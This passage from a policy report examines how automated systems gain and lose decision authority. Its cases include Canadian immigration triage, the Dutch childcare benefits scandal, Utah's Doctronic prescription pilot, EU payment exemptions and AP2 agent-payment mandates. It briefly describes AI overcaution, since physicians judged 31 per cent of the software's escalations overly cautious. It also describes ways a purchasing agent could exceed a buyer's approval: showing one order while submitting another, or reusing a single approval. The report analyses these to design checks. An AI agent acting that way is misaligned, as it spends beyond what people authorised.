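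By contrast, IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) explains that officers who handle work permits for people already in Canada do see the sorting result, in a spreadsheet. The department trains them not to let it influence their decisions, and the user manual states that the groups are administrative and don't indicate risk. Staff wrote all the rules for these tools without using machine learning.

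Critics object less to the automatic approvals than to what happens to the other applicants. The work-permit assessment has "yes" as the answer to whether the stakes of the decisions are very high, but rates the likely impact on people's rights, health and economic interests as "little to no impact", largely because the tools can't refuse anyone. The tools can still affect who gets refused. Suppose two groups of applicants are equally eligible, and the software approves 80 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second. If officers assess the rest and wrongly refuse 5 per cent of the eligible people they see, they refuse 1 per cent of the first group and 3 per cent of the second.

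Whether anything like this happens in Canada depends on how the software picks routine cases. Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, which draws on records released under access-to-information law, describes two sets of rules, one written by officers and one derived by software from past decisions. The "confidence threshold" of a derived rule reflects how consistently a combination of characteristics led to the same outcome. It measures agreement with earlier officers, so if those officers were unfair to some group, a high-confidence rule can repeat their unfairness.

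Brunner and Tao (2023) similarly argue that historical data builds old bias into the assessment and that the burden appears to fall on racialised applicants from busy visa offices in the Global South. IRCC replies that legal, policy and immigration experts examine the rules for discrimination. It also keeps the rules secret to prevent fraud, which makes it hard for outsiders to check either claim. The department does say that in one programme, for visitor records, officers still approve most applications that the software doesn't classify as routine.

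The other complaint is about delay. Das and colleagues studied Reddit posts in which applicants compared waiting times and guessed at the reasons for refusals. One reported that the official processing time had grown from about 210 days to more than 390. Another wanted her parents with her before her baby was born in November. The posts aren't a representative sample, and their writers generally couldn't tell whether software had affected their applications. They are good evidence that applicants can't see how the system works, but much weaker evidence that the sorting caused the delays.

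According to Meurrens Law, the Federal Court held in *Luk v. Canada* (2024) that using algorithms to process applications isn't in itself procedurally unfair. An applicant can still argue that a particular system treated her unfairly, if she can find out enough about it.

### How a high-risk label can bias the reviewer

Both Canadian programmes try to prevent officers from treating the software's sorting as evidence. Meurrens Law worries that an officer who knows which tier an application is in "might be implicitly swayed". A high-risk label prompts the reviewer to look carefully, but it can also lead her to expect problems.

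The Dutch tax authorities' system for childcare benefits had no comparable protection. It used a *risk classification model*, which Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) defines as a system that scored applications by their risk of being inaccurate. Nationality was one of the risk factors, and the model flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals. A civil servant had to review each flagged case by hand. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the civil servant got no information about why the score was high.

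OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* describes how the government ordered tens of thousands of parents to repay money they supposedly owed, sometimes more than €100,000. The discrimination came from officials as well as the model. EDRi's *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines* reports that when officials suspected some people with links to a particular nationality of fraud, they also searched by hand for all applicants of that nationality.

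A risk score is hard to review without the reasons for it. If the system reports that the income on a form doesn't match the payroll record, the reviewer can compare the two and clear the claimant in a few minutes. If it reports only "high risk", she doesn't know what to check. She may keep looking until she notices that a receipt is missing, and then assume that this is the problem the system detected. If nationality raised the score, it has also influenced her review without her knowing. She can't explain the score to the claimant either, because she was never given an explanation herself.

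The label can also affect the model's future scores. Amnesty International describes a self-learning model that produced a "discriminatory loop". This could happen, for example, if reviewers look harder at flagged files and find more mistakes in them, and developers then train the model on those findings. The model would appear to be right about the people it flagged, even if the files that nobody opened contained just as many mistakes.

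The Dutch case documents an unexplained label but no measured effect on officials' decisions. To measure the effect, an agency could give the same files to two groups of officials and show the score to only one group. The result would matter for the review-threshold calculation. If the label makes reviewers more likely to accept a wrong refusal, they catch a smaller share of wrong refusals in the cases the agency sends them, and a catch rate measured on unlabelled test files would be too high.

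Hiding the score, as IRCC does for visitor visas, is only a partial remedy. An officer who receives an application for a full eligibility review may still guess that the software didn't consider it routine. That guess is less reliable if the queue also contains enough applications that the software would have approved. The ones that IRCC sends back for full review could therefore help, provided that they look like the others.

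## Extending and withdrawing authority

The agency's threshold for review depends on how often the model is wrong, which nobody knows when a system is new. The usual solution is to start the system on a narrow job, have people check everything it does, and reduce the checking as evidence builds up. The hard parts are deciding how much evidence is enough and what should happen if the system later gets worse. Utah's published contract with a company whose software renews prescriptions is an unusually full example of this approach.

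### Doctronic's job in Utah

In Utah, Doctronic's AI health assistant can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the law doesn't ordinarily allow this, but Utah officials waived the requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

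The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets terms for prescription renewals by an AI system. The patient proves her identity and photographs the label or the bottle. The software checks Surescripts, a network with records of dispensed drugs, for a more recent prescription. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in her health. If it finds conflicting information or the case is too complex, it must escalate to a physician. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI system.

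The software may renew only the drugs on a *formulary*, a list of about 190 that includes blood pressure tablets, antidepressants and birth control. It may not start a treatment or change a dose. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring as exclusions.

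That last exclusion is less clear than it sounds. The formulary includes the diabetes drug metformin, and the memo lists a kidney test as relevant to renewing it. The memo also proposes requiring a blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, another drug on the list. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, rejects the idea that renewals are low-risk, because a patient's condition may have changed or her laboratory work may be overdue.

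### The three phases

The agreement reduces the amount of review in steps.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month |

Phase two is already an automatic tier, since a patient can collect the drug before any physician has looked at her case. The physician may still be able to stop her before she finishes it.

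Some published accounts give different numbers. The law firm Hooper Lundy writes in *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026) that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, but the agreement sets the total at 250 patients. The formulary has at least nine classes, so the firm's version would require at least 2,250 reviews. Under the agreement, if each patient renewed one drug and requests were spread evenly, physicians would review renewals for one or two patients per drug.

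Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a 10 per cent sample. This also conflicts with the agreement, under which physicians review all renewals in phase two and sampling starts in phase three. The signed terms apply unless the state has amended them in writing.

Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" as well as reach the 250th patient before phase one can end, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The agreement names the measures, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no pass mark for any of them.

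The pilot was still in phase one seven months after its launch in January 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare. In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, described a pilot in which a doctor had to approve every renewal. The agreement's twelve-month term ended later that month. Doctronic could ask for one extension of up to a year, so its authority since then depends on whether the state extended or amended the agreement. An expiry date is probably the easiest way to withdraw authority, because it takes effect even if nobody is paying attention.

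### Five months of results

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and escalated the other 28 per cent. Physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals. They wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, about the rest, which went to a second physician. According to Fierce Healthcare, the first or second physician found 97 per cent of the recommended renewals appropriate. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* adds that physicians judged 31 per cent of the escalations overly cautious.

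For every 1,000 requests, the software recommended 720 renewals. The first physician questioned about 65 of them, and both physicians questioned about 22. In phase two, all 720 would have gone to a pharmacy before anyone could ask for a laboratory result.

The 97 per cent figure somewhat favours the software, because a second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned. The second physician could clear those renewals but had no chance to question the ones the first had accepted. The comparison would be fairer if some of the accepted renewals also went to a second physician. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the Medical Licensing Board, reports that reviewers agree with the software as often as they agree with each other. If that holds up, some of the disagreement depends on which physician got the case.

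The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If the software failed to ask about a new symptom, the physician might not know about it either, and the two could agree on a bad renewal. In its memo, the state acknowledges that a dispensing record lacks the test results and hospital notes found in a full medical record. It recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share those records but would let patients decline. The American College of Physicians objected that agreement rates alone don't establish that the software is safe to use independently.

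The state has since started an independent evaluation. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, notes that after about three months nobody had reported a serious safety incident and Doctronic had rated no disagreement worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found possible vulnerabilities. The lack of incidents is weak evidence that the software is safe, because a physician had authorised every prescription.

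### The Board's objection and Mello's warning

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, who might otherwise stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

The Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the AI office refused the next day, saying that physicians were reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that the state could modify or cancel the pilot if Doctronic missed its safety benchmarks, and that the Board's role was advisory.

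The argument that a physician checks everything first is a reasonable answer about phase one, but it no longer works in phases two and three, which are meant to let software authorise refills without a clinician. That was the Board's main worry. The state would need to use the pilot's results to justify moving to those phases, and it hasn't announced what results would be good enough.

In a commentary described by TechTarget, Stanford health policy researcher Michelle Mello warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to a system after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic's chief executives have already discussed two such changes with Fierce Healthcare. One hopes to add injectables such as GLP-1 drugs once the system has proved safe, and the other said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The state's AI office can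 agree to a wider formulary by amending the proposal in writing, in consultation with the licensing division.

Mello also found the contract unclear about who is accountable if the software injures someone. After reviewing Doctronic's terms of service, the state proposed in its memo to remove a clause denying any liability for malpractice. The State of Utah slides now list Mello among the state's healthcare AI advisers.

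Utah has changed its approach in newer pilots. Nolla Health's software prescribes acne creams and gels. Its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), has from the start barred the company from disclaiming liability for harm. Nolla also met the Board before launch, and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician chosen by the Board will oversee the reviews.

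Nolla also has explicit pass marks. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), it can move to the next phase only if physicians agree with at least 95 per cent of its prescriptions, it misses no "hard stops" (cases where the patient doesn't qualify for the drug), and the state approves the move. Doctronic would fail a 95 per cent test if only its first physicians' answers counted, but would pass if a second physician's approval also counted. The state should therefore decide how to count disagreements before it sees the results.

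### What a clean trial can prove

Suppose the grant agency copies Utah's numbers, and officials check the first 250 payments the model recommends and find no mistakes. If the model's true error rate is p, the chance of 250 correct recommendations is (1 − p)^250. At an error rate of 1.2 per cent, that chance is about 5 per cent. The agency can therefore rule out error rates above 1.2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but it can't rule out lower rates, such as 1 per cent.

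With 8,000 low-risk claims a month, an error rate of 1.2 per cent means 96 wrong payments a month. If the next 1,000 cases are also clean, the limit falls to 0.24 per cent, or about 19 wrong payments. Dividing 3 by the total number of clean cases gives these limits, a shortcut statisticians call the *rule of three*.

The rule also shows how long a trial has to be. The insurer in the earlier example needed an error rate of at most 0.27 per cent to pay a $5,000 claim without review, and would need about 1,100 cases without an error to show that. For the $500 claim, it would need about 110.

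All this assumes that officials notice every mistake. If they catch only some, a trial with no detected mistakes is weaker evidence, because others may have gone unnoticed. The table gives the number of wrong payments a month that such a trial can't rule out.

| Cases checked | Officials catch every mistake | They catch 60 per cent | They catch 15 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 96 | 160 | 640 |
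| 1,250 | 19 | 32 | 128 |

If officials catch 15 per cent of errors, 1,250 checks give less assurance than 250 checks by officials who catch every error. Improving the reviews could be cheaper than extending the trial.

The cases in the trial also have to resemble the ones that come later, because a low overall error rate can hide a high one in a small group. Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel all reduce blood clotting and can cause dangerous bleeding. If the first 250 patients were spread evenly over Doctronic's formulary, about four of them would be taking one of these drugs. Four renewals without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 53 per cent. (This figure uses the full formula because the rule of three is too rough for such small numbers.) If only ten of Nolla's first 100 patients should trigger a hard stop, the software could catch all ten and still have a true miss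 rate of about a quarter.

Requiring a perfect record can exclude good systems. A model that makes one mistake in 1,000 cases has a 22 per cent chance of making at least one in 250 cases, and a 71 per cent chance in 1,250. If the agency allowed one mistake in 1,250 cases, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 0.38 per cent, or 30 wrong payments a month, which it might consider acceptable. The agency should decide how many mistakes to allow before the trial starts. Otherwise it will be tempted to extend the trial until the results look good, or to decide afterwards that an awkward mistake doesn't count.

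### Sampling the automatic tier

Like the insurer with its low-value claims, the agency has to keep checking a random sample after it gives the model more authority. The error rate could rise if, for example, employers change the format of their payslips or people learn which details affect the model's output.

With 8,000 automatic payments a month, a 5 per cent sample contains 400. Suppose the normal error rate is 0.2 per cent and officials catch every mistake in the sample. They would expect to find about one a month, so a single mistake is no cause for concern. If the agency investigates whenever they find four or more, it will have a false alarm in about 1 per cent of months. If the true error rate rises to 1 per cent, the agency has a 57 per cent chance of noticing in the first month and an 81 per cent chance within two months. After two months, the model may have made 160 wrong payments.

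Reviewing the same percentage of renewals gives much less protection in a small programme. If Doctronic's software renewed 200 prescriptions a month in phase three, a 5 per cent sample would contain ten. If 1 per cent of renewals were wrong, physicians would find a mistake in roughly one month out of ten. Utah would do better to set a minimum number of reviews as well as a percentage, and to sample the riskiest drugs more heavily. The agreement requires quarterly analysis of escalated cases, but the most important mistakes here are in cases the software failed to escalate.

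### Why a new version should restart the trial

Trial results apply only to the version of the system that was tested. Doctronic, for example, plans to make its software less overcautious. For every 1,000 requests, the software escalated 280, and physicians considered about 87 of those escalations unnecessary. If the company tuned the system to renew exactly those, the number of recommended renewals would rise from 720 to about 807. The 91 per cent agreement rate doesn't cover the 87 new renewals, which the tested version had escalated. In practice, the tuned system would probably also recommend renewal for some of the other 193 or so requests, which physicians thought it was right to escalate.

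In its proposal, the company promises regular updates and "feedback loops" that use clinical outcomes in training. The agreement does not require a changed system to return to phase one, so Mello's worry applies to the software as well as the formulary.

Correcting a spelling mistake shouldn't restart the whole trial. The agency could first run the new version on old claims and compare its answers with the old version's. If the answers are identical, a short trial may be enough. If some differ, officials should review those claims, because the old record no longer applies to them. Replacing the underlying language model should restart the trial in full, because the new model can handle familiar cases in the same way and still fail on unusual ones that the test set doesn't contain. The contract has to require the supplier to notify the agency when it replaces the model, because the agency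 can't respond to a change it doesn't know about.

### European payments and automatic demotion

In the EU, customers who pay online normally have to prove their identity in two ways, such as with a password and a phone, a requirement known as *strong customer authentication*. Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389 lets banks and payment companies skip this step for payments that their software classifies as low-risk. The largest payment a provider may exempt depends on its measured fraud rate.

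| Largest exempt payment | Fraud limit for cards | Fraud limit for credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A provider calculates its fraud rate each quarter by dividing the value of fraudulent payments by the value of all payments of the same type. If the rate goes above the limit, the provider must report this to its regulator immediately. After two consecutive quarters above the limit, it must stop using the exemption for that band, and it can resume only after a quarter within the limit. A card provider whose fraud rate rises from 0.05 to 0.08 per cent can therefore lose the €250 band but keep the €100 one.

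These rules leave less to judgement than Utah's agreement does, and they rely on outcomes rather than on whether a reviewer agrees with the machine. Using outcomes is easier in payments, because customers often notice money missing from their accounts. A patient whose kidneys are slowly getting worse may not connect the decline with a prescription renewal three months earlier.

The fraud rate, however, includes payments that went through full authentication, so it can hide a high rate of fraud among exempt payments. Suppose 80 per cent of a provider's card payments by value are authenticated, with a fraud rate of 0.02 per cent, and the exempt 20 per cent have a rate of 0.2 per cent. The overall rate is 0.056 per cent, so the provider qualifies for the €250 band even though the fraud rate on its exempt payments is more than three times the limit. The grant agency should calculate the error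 rate of its automatic tier separately.

Under another exemption, a provider can skip authentication for online payments of up to €30, but only until the payments since the last authentication total more than €100 or number more than five, depending on which limit it uses. Each payment is low-risk by itself, and the cumulative limit stops a thief from making many of them. The agency could similarly let the model pay a claimant £200 automatically, but require an official to approve further payments once she has received £600 in a year.

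The limits in the table may change. In November 2025, EU legislators reached a provisional deal on a Payment Services Regulation to replace the present framework, and new technical standards are due to follow. Anyone using the limits should check whether they still apply.

### Gold cards for doctors

American health insurers often require doctors to get approval before giving a treatment, a process called prior authorization. Some states have passed "gold card" laws, which exempt doctors whose requests the insurer nearly always approves. Under these laws a doctor, rather than an automated system, earns more authority, but the measurement problem is much the same.

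Under the law Texas passed in 2021, a doctor qualified for an exemption from prior authorization for a service if an insurer had approved at least 90 per cent of her requests for it over six months. The insurer could withdraw the exemption if fewer than 90 per cent of the claims in a random sample of five to twenty of her later ones met its criteria for medical necessity.

Samples this small often lead to wrong decisions. With twenty claims, a doctor keeps her exemption if no more than two fail. A doctor whose true pass rate is exactly 90 per cent would lose it by chance about a third of the time, while one whose true pass rate is only 80 per cent would keep it about a fifth of the time. With five claims, a single failure ends the exemption, so a doctor with a true pass rate of 95 per cent would lose it in nearly one review out of four.

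Few doctors have an exemption. The Texas Medical Association has cited a figure of about 3 per cent of the state's doctors and other providers. One likely reason is that doctors must qualify separately for each service with each insurer, so a doctor can send hundreds of requests a year and still have too few of any one kind. In 2025 Texas lengthened the evaluation period to a year, which should help doctors who send few requests. The low uptake doesn't show whether exempt doctors give more unnecessary treatment, which is what an insurer would most want to know before extending exemptions.

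An agency that divides its claims into narrow types could run into the same problem. If it required 1,250 clean cases for each type, the rare types would never reach the automatic tier. That may be the right result, since the agency has little evidence about them.

### Rules for demotion

Utah can end the Doctronic agreement at any time and for any reason. If the company fails to meet its obligations, the state can ask for a plan to fix the problem and cancel the agreement if the plan is inadequate. The state is not required to use these powers in response to any particular result.

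The state has preferred to narrow the formulary. Its May memo proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. For the three anti-clotting drugs, it proposed a physician visit at about day 90 and screening questions about bleeding before each refill, with any positive answer sending the case to a physician. It also proposed that the software no longer renew short courses of steroids by itself. The State of Utah slides confirm that one drug came off the list, while HealthDay reports two. Doctronic's authority has thus been reduced before it has received any of the independence planned for phase two.

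The grant agency could combine this kind of narrow demotion with fixed triggers like those in the payment rules. One possible set would be:

- If the model decides a claim that the law reserves for a person, the agency stops that type of automatic payment the same day.
- If officials find four or more mistakes in the monthly sample of 400, the affected claim types return to the review tier while the agency investigates.
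- If the supplier changes the model, the new version starts again with full review.
- If officials skip the monthly sample, the automatic tier pauses until they have done it.

The last trigger deals with the likeliest failure, which is that a busy office stops checking because the checks never find anything.

When a model is demoted, people also have to take over its work. If all 8,000 claims return to the review tier, the reviewers' load would rise from 100 claims a day to 500, and they may be out of practice with ordinary cases. Families would wait weeks for their grants, and a manager who knows this will look for reasons to ignore the trigger. If the problem is limited to the 500 claims a month from self-employed people, returning only those would add 25 a day, which the office could probably handle with some overtime. The agency should work out these numbers before it promotes the model,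 and keep enough trained reviewers for the largest demotion it might have to make.

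## Recording consent and authorization

When the grant agency replaces its model or gives it more authority, the agency has to work out which earlier permissions still apply. A claimant may have read a notice about the old model in March and agreed to let software decide her claim. If the database holds only "consent: yes", nobody can tell in October whether her consent covers the new model or a second claim.

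### What a yes or no leaves out

A "no" in a consent field is just as vague, because it could mean that the claimant never saw the question, refused, or gave consent that has since expired. The agency should ask the first claimant, not ask the second again, and perhaps invite the third to renew. Pandit, Lindquist and Krog (2024), in *Implementing ISO/IEC TS 27560:2023 Consent Records and Receipts for GDPR and DGA*, list several states that consent can be in, including requested, given, refused, withdrawn and expired.

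The specification they implement, ISO/IEC's *Privacy technologies* (2023), requires an organisation to keep the version of the notice that the person saw and to record when and how it presented the notice and obtained consent. The specification covers consent to the use of personal data, so a company that wants to record permission for a purchase must add its own fields, which the specification allows. A draft revision, ISO/IEC's *Structure of Personally Identifiable Information (PII) Processing Records*, would become a full International Standard.

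### A sample record

The invented records below use the same fields for a claimant's consent and a buyer's approval of an order that an AI agent prepared.

| Field | Claimant's consent | Buyer's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | C-48213 | A-0917 |
| Person and role | Claimant; affected person | Purchasing officer; user, may spend up to $25,000 |
| Who may rely on it | The grant agency | The company's purchasing agent |
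| What the person saw | Notice version 3, in English; copy stored | Order screen; copy stored |
| Action or purpose | Let software decide one hardship claim | Place one order for two machines |
| Limits | This claim; income data only | Named supplier and address; $18,000 in total |
| Time and manner | 3 March, 14:10; separate tick box | 6 October, 10:01; approve button |
| Expiry | The decision, or 3 June if earlier | First use, or 10:06 if earlier |
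| How to withdraw | Same web page, or by phone | Cancel button, until the order goes out |
| Proof that a person gave it | Signed-in session and a code sent to her phone | Tap on a security key that the agent can't operate |
| Events so far | Given | Given |

The role field distinguishes the claimant's consent from a user's authorization or a reviewer's approval. For the buyer, it also includes her spending limit. The company should still check her current limit before it places the order, because she may have changed jobs since she approved the purchase.

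The agency needs a stored copy of the notice because a linked page may change. In the version by Pandit and colleagues, the field for how the person expressed consent is optional. An agency that expects disputes should make it compulsory, since it shows whether the claimant ticked the box herself.

Under the ISO/IEC specification, one record can cover several purposes, but any event in that record then applies to all of them. If the claimant agreed to automated handling and a satisfaction survey in a single record, the agency couldn't record that she had withdrawn from only the survey, as it could with separate records.

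The specification also describes a *consent receipt*, a copy of the record, or a reference to it, that the person keeps. A claimant with a full copy can complain even if the agency has lost the original. But the only required contents are an identifier and a version number, and Pandit and colleagues found no law that requires receipts. They also point out that a consent record can't prove by itself that the consent was valid. Someone still has to read the stored notice and judge whether the claimant could have understood it.

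### Binding an approval to one action

The buyer's record is useful only if the company can tell whether the order the agent places is the one she approved. It can do this with a *hash*, a short string that a computer calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, changing even one digit gives a different hash, and finding a second text with the same hash is practically impossible.

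The approval could work like this:

1. The purchasing system writes the order in a standard format, so that the same order always gives the same hash.
2. It shows that order to the buyer.
3. When she approves, it stores the hash with a single-use number and an expiry time, and signs the record with a key that the agent can't use.
4. When the agent submits an order, the system calculates its hash again. It checks that the two hashes match, that the number is unused and that the approval hasn't expired.
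5. It marks the number as used in the same step as it accepts the order, so two copies that arrive together can't both succeed.

The hash alone wouldn't stop the agent from placing the same order twice, so the approval also needs the single-use number. However, the agent may have a legitimate reason to resend an order, such as a connection that failed before it got a reply. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a column by Vivek Vuppala, who has built AI products for businesses, suggests that an identical retry should return the original tracking number without creating a second request.

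None of this proves that the buyer saw the right order. If the agent controls the screen, it can display an order for two machines and submit the hash of an order for twenty. The system that calculates the hash therefore also has to generate the display from the same data.

### Two machines or twenty

In *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky imagines an employee who approves a machinery order just before the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a different delivery address. With the sample record above, the order might go as follows.

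At 10:01 the buyer approves two machines at $9,000 each, and the approval is valid for five minutes. At 10:03 the agent finds the revised spreadsheet, which lists twenty machines for another site. It submits the new order with the existing approval. The approval is unexpired and unused, but the new order's hash doesn't match the hash of the approved order, so the system refuses it. The new total is $180,000, which exceeds the buyer's $25,000 limit, so the request has to go to someone with more authority.

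After the refusal, the approval for two machines remains valid until 10:06. If a manager approves the order for twenty at 10:05, the agent could place both orders and the company would receive twenty-two machines. The hash check can't prevent this, since both orders would match their approvals. Tsipursky argues that a material change should invalidate the earlier approval. To do that, the system needs a reference number linking the two versions of the purchase, and it has to cancel the first approval as soon as the agent submits the second.

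An exact match can also be too strict. If shipping costs rise by $5, the hash changes and the buyer has to approve the order again. If this happens often, she may stop reading the screen. The company could instead let her approve limits, such as exactly two machines from this supplier for at most $18,200, and have the purchasing system check each limit. She would then be approving a range of possible orders, including some she hasn't seen.

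### Signed mandates in AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced for purchases by AI agents, supports both kinds of approval. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the agent carries two signed records called *mandates*. The checkout mandate shows the shop that the agent may buy specific goods, and the payment mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. The shop signs its final offer, and both mandates include a hash of that offer, so the agent can't use them for a different basket.

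If the user is present, she sees and approves the final basket on a *trusted surface*, a screen that no language model may run. The protocol also requires ordinary, predictable code to check the mandates, because it treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker.

In the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a shopper who will be absent when the purchase is made approves limits in advance. The resulting *open* mandates contain the agent's public key, which ties them to that agent. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it fills in *closed* mandates for that purchase and signs them itself. The shop and the payment companies then check the purchase against the shopper's limits. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

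*Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, a guide from the payment company Worldline that uses older names for the mandates, describes a customer who tells an agent to buy limited-edition trainers from a particular shop on their release next Tuesday if they cost less than €250. Her instruction doesn't include a size, so an agent that bought the wrong one would still be within the limits she signed. Because the agent drafts the mandates, the customer has to notice on the trusted surface that the size is missing.

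AP2 forbids an agent from reusing an open mandate unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt. Without this rule, an agent could use one permission to buy the same trainers from several sellers. The rule depends partly on the agent obeying it. A shop sees only its own order, so the company that releases the payment details can more easily notice a second purchase.

Proof that a person approved can also vary in strength. AP2 accepts a signature made with the user's own credential or one from an agent provider on a trusted list. In the second case, the shop relies on the provider's assurance that the user agreed. The mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute, but AP2 lets others decide how long to keep them.

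### How far AP2 has spread

AP2 has strong backing but is still at an early stage. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that Google claimed support from more than 60 firms at launch, including Mastercard and PayPal. Google has since given the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops sign-in standards. Version 0.2, which added purchases made while the user is absent, is a pre-release, according to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that will develop the protocol further.

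None of this measures how many people pay with AP2 mandates, and agents can make live payments without AP2. In April 2026, for example, an agent used a Dutch customer's bank card to book a coffee tasting. The payment went through Mastercard's own system, Agent Pay, according to PPC Land's *Mastercard and Rabobank complete first AI agent payment in the Netherlands*.

The payments industry hasn't settled on one method either. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) describes payment firms still trying to connect their systems in September. *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that EMVCo, which maintains card-payment standards, is developing a way for shops, banks and card networks to see what a customer authorized. *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (PYMNTS, 2026) predicts that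 no single protocol will win. A company that adopts AP2 now should keep its own approval records in a form it can convert later.

### What GDPR Article 7 requires as proof

AP2 records permission from the user who gives the agent a task. An affected person may never have dealt with the agent, so she needs a consent flag and record of her own. If an organisation relies on her consent to use her personal data, Article 7 of the GDPR sets four conditions:

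- The organisation must be able to demonstrate that she consented.
- If it asks for consent in a document that also covers other matters, it must keep the request clearly distinguishable and use plain language.
- It must tell her beforehand that she can withdraw at any time, and make withdrawing as easy as consenting.
- In judging whether she consented freely, it must give great weight to whether it made a contract or service conditional on consent it didn't need.

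The article doesn't prescribe a form of proof. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, suggests in its 2020 guidelines on consent that a website could keep details of the session, the steps the person went through and a copy of what she saw. Showing that the website was correctly set up isn't enough. If a claimant disputes in October that she consented in March, a general description of the form doesn't show what happened in her case.

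In *Orange Romania* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice considered a phone company's contracts, which stated that customers agreed to let it keep copies of their identity documents. The company's sales staff had ticked the consent box themselves. The court held that a contract couldn't demonstrate valid consent if the company had ticked the box before the customer signed. Customers who objected had to sign an additional form, which the court held could unduly restrict their freedom to refuse.

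Consent under Article 22 has to be explicit, so the grant agency needs to ask a separate question about automated decisions. The claimant has to answer it herself, and the agency can't treat a missing answer as consent.

### Whether consent to automation is free

Suppose the agency's software pays a claim within minutes, while a claimant who refuses automation waits ten working days for an official. She may feel unable to refuse if her rent is due on Friday. Under the GDPR's explanatory Recital 42, consent isn't free if a person can't refuse or withdraw it without detriment.

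The agency could reply that the ten days aren't a penalty, since an official needs time to read the file. This argument is reasonable if claimants waited just as long before the agency introduced the model. It is weaker if the agency has since cut its staff, because the agency is then partly responsible for the wait.

If 5 per cent of the 8,000 low-risk claimants refuse automation, reviewers get 400 extra claims a month, or 20 a day. An office that can decide only the 100 high-risk claims it already receives each day would have a backlog of 1,200 claims after three months, or twelve days' work. If one reviewer can decide 20 claims a day, hiring one more would prevent the backlog. Consent is easier to defend when the agency has paid for enough reviewers to make refusal practical.

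Even with extra staff, the claimant is still dealing with the state. Under Recital 43, consent is unlikely to be free where there is a clear imbalance between the parties, particularly if one is a public authority. The Board's guidelines accept that it can be free in some cases, such as when residents join a council's email list about roadworks and the same information is available elsewhere. But someone claiming a hardship grant needs the money and probably can't get it from another agency, so she may tick any box that seems likely to speed up her claim.

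The agency would therefore do better to seek a law that authorises automated awards, with safeguards, than to rely on consent. It can still let claimants ask for an official. The flag would then record an objection, and the agency wouldn't have to argue that everyone who left it blank had freely agreed.

### The German tax return's free-text field

Since 2017, section 155(4) of Germany's Fiscal Code has allowed tax offices to issue income tax assessments entirely by machine if there is no reason for an official to handle the case. Taxpayers don't have to consent, but section 150(7) requires returns that might be handled this way to include a section or data field where they can enter anything they think requires an official. Section 155(4) treats such an entry as a reason to take the return out of fully automatic processing.

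The form's instructions are for taxpayers to use the field if they want the office to consider further or different facts, or if they have knowingly taken a legal position that differs from the tax administration's, but not merely because they are sending receipts. A taxpayer who claims an unusual home-office expense can explain why she thinks it qualifies, and an official must consider the explanation.

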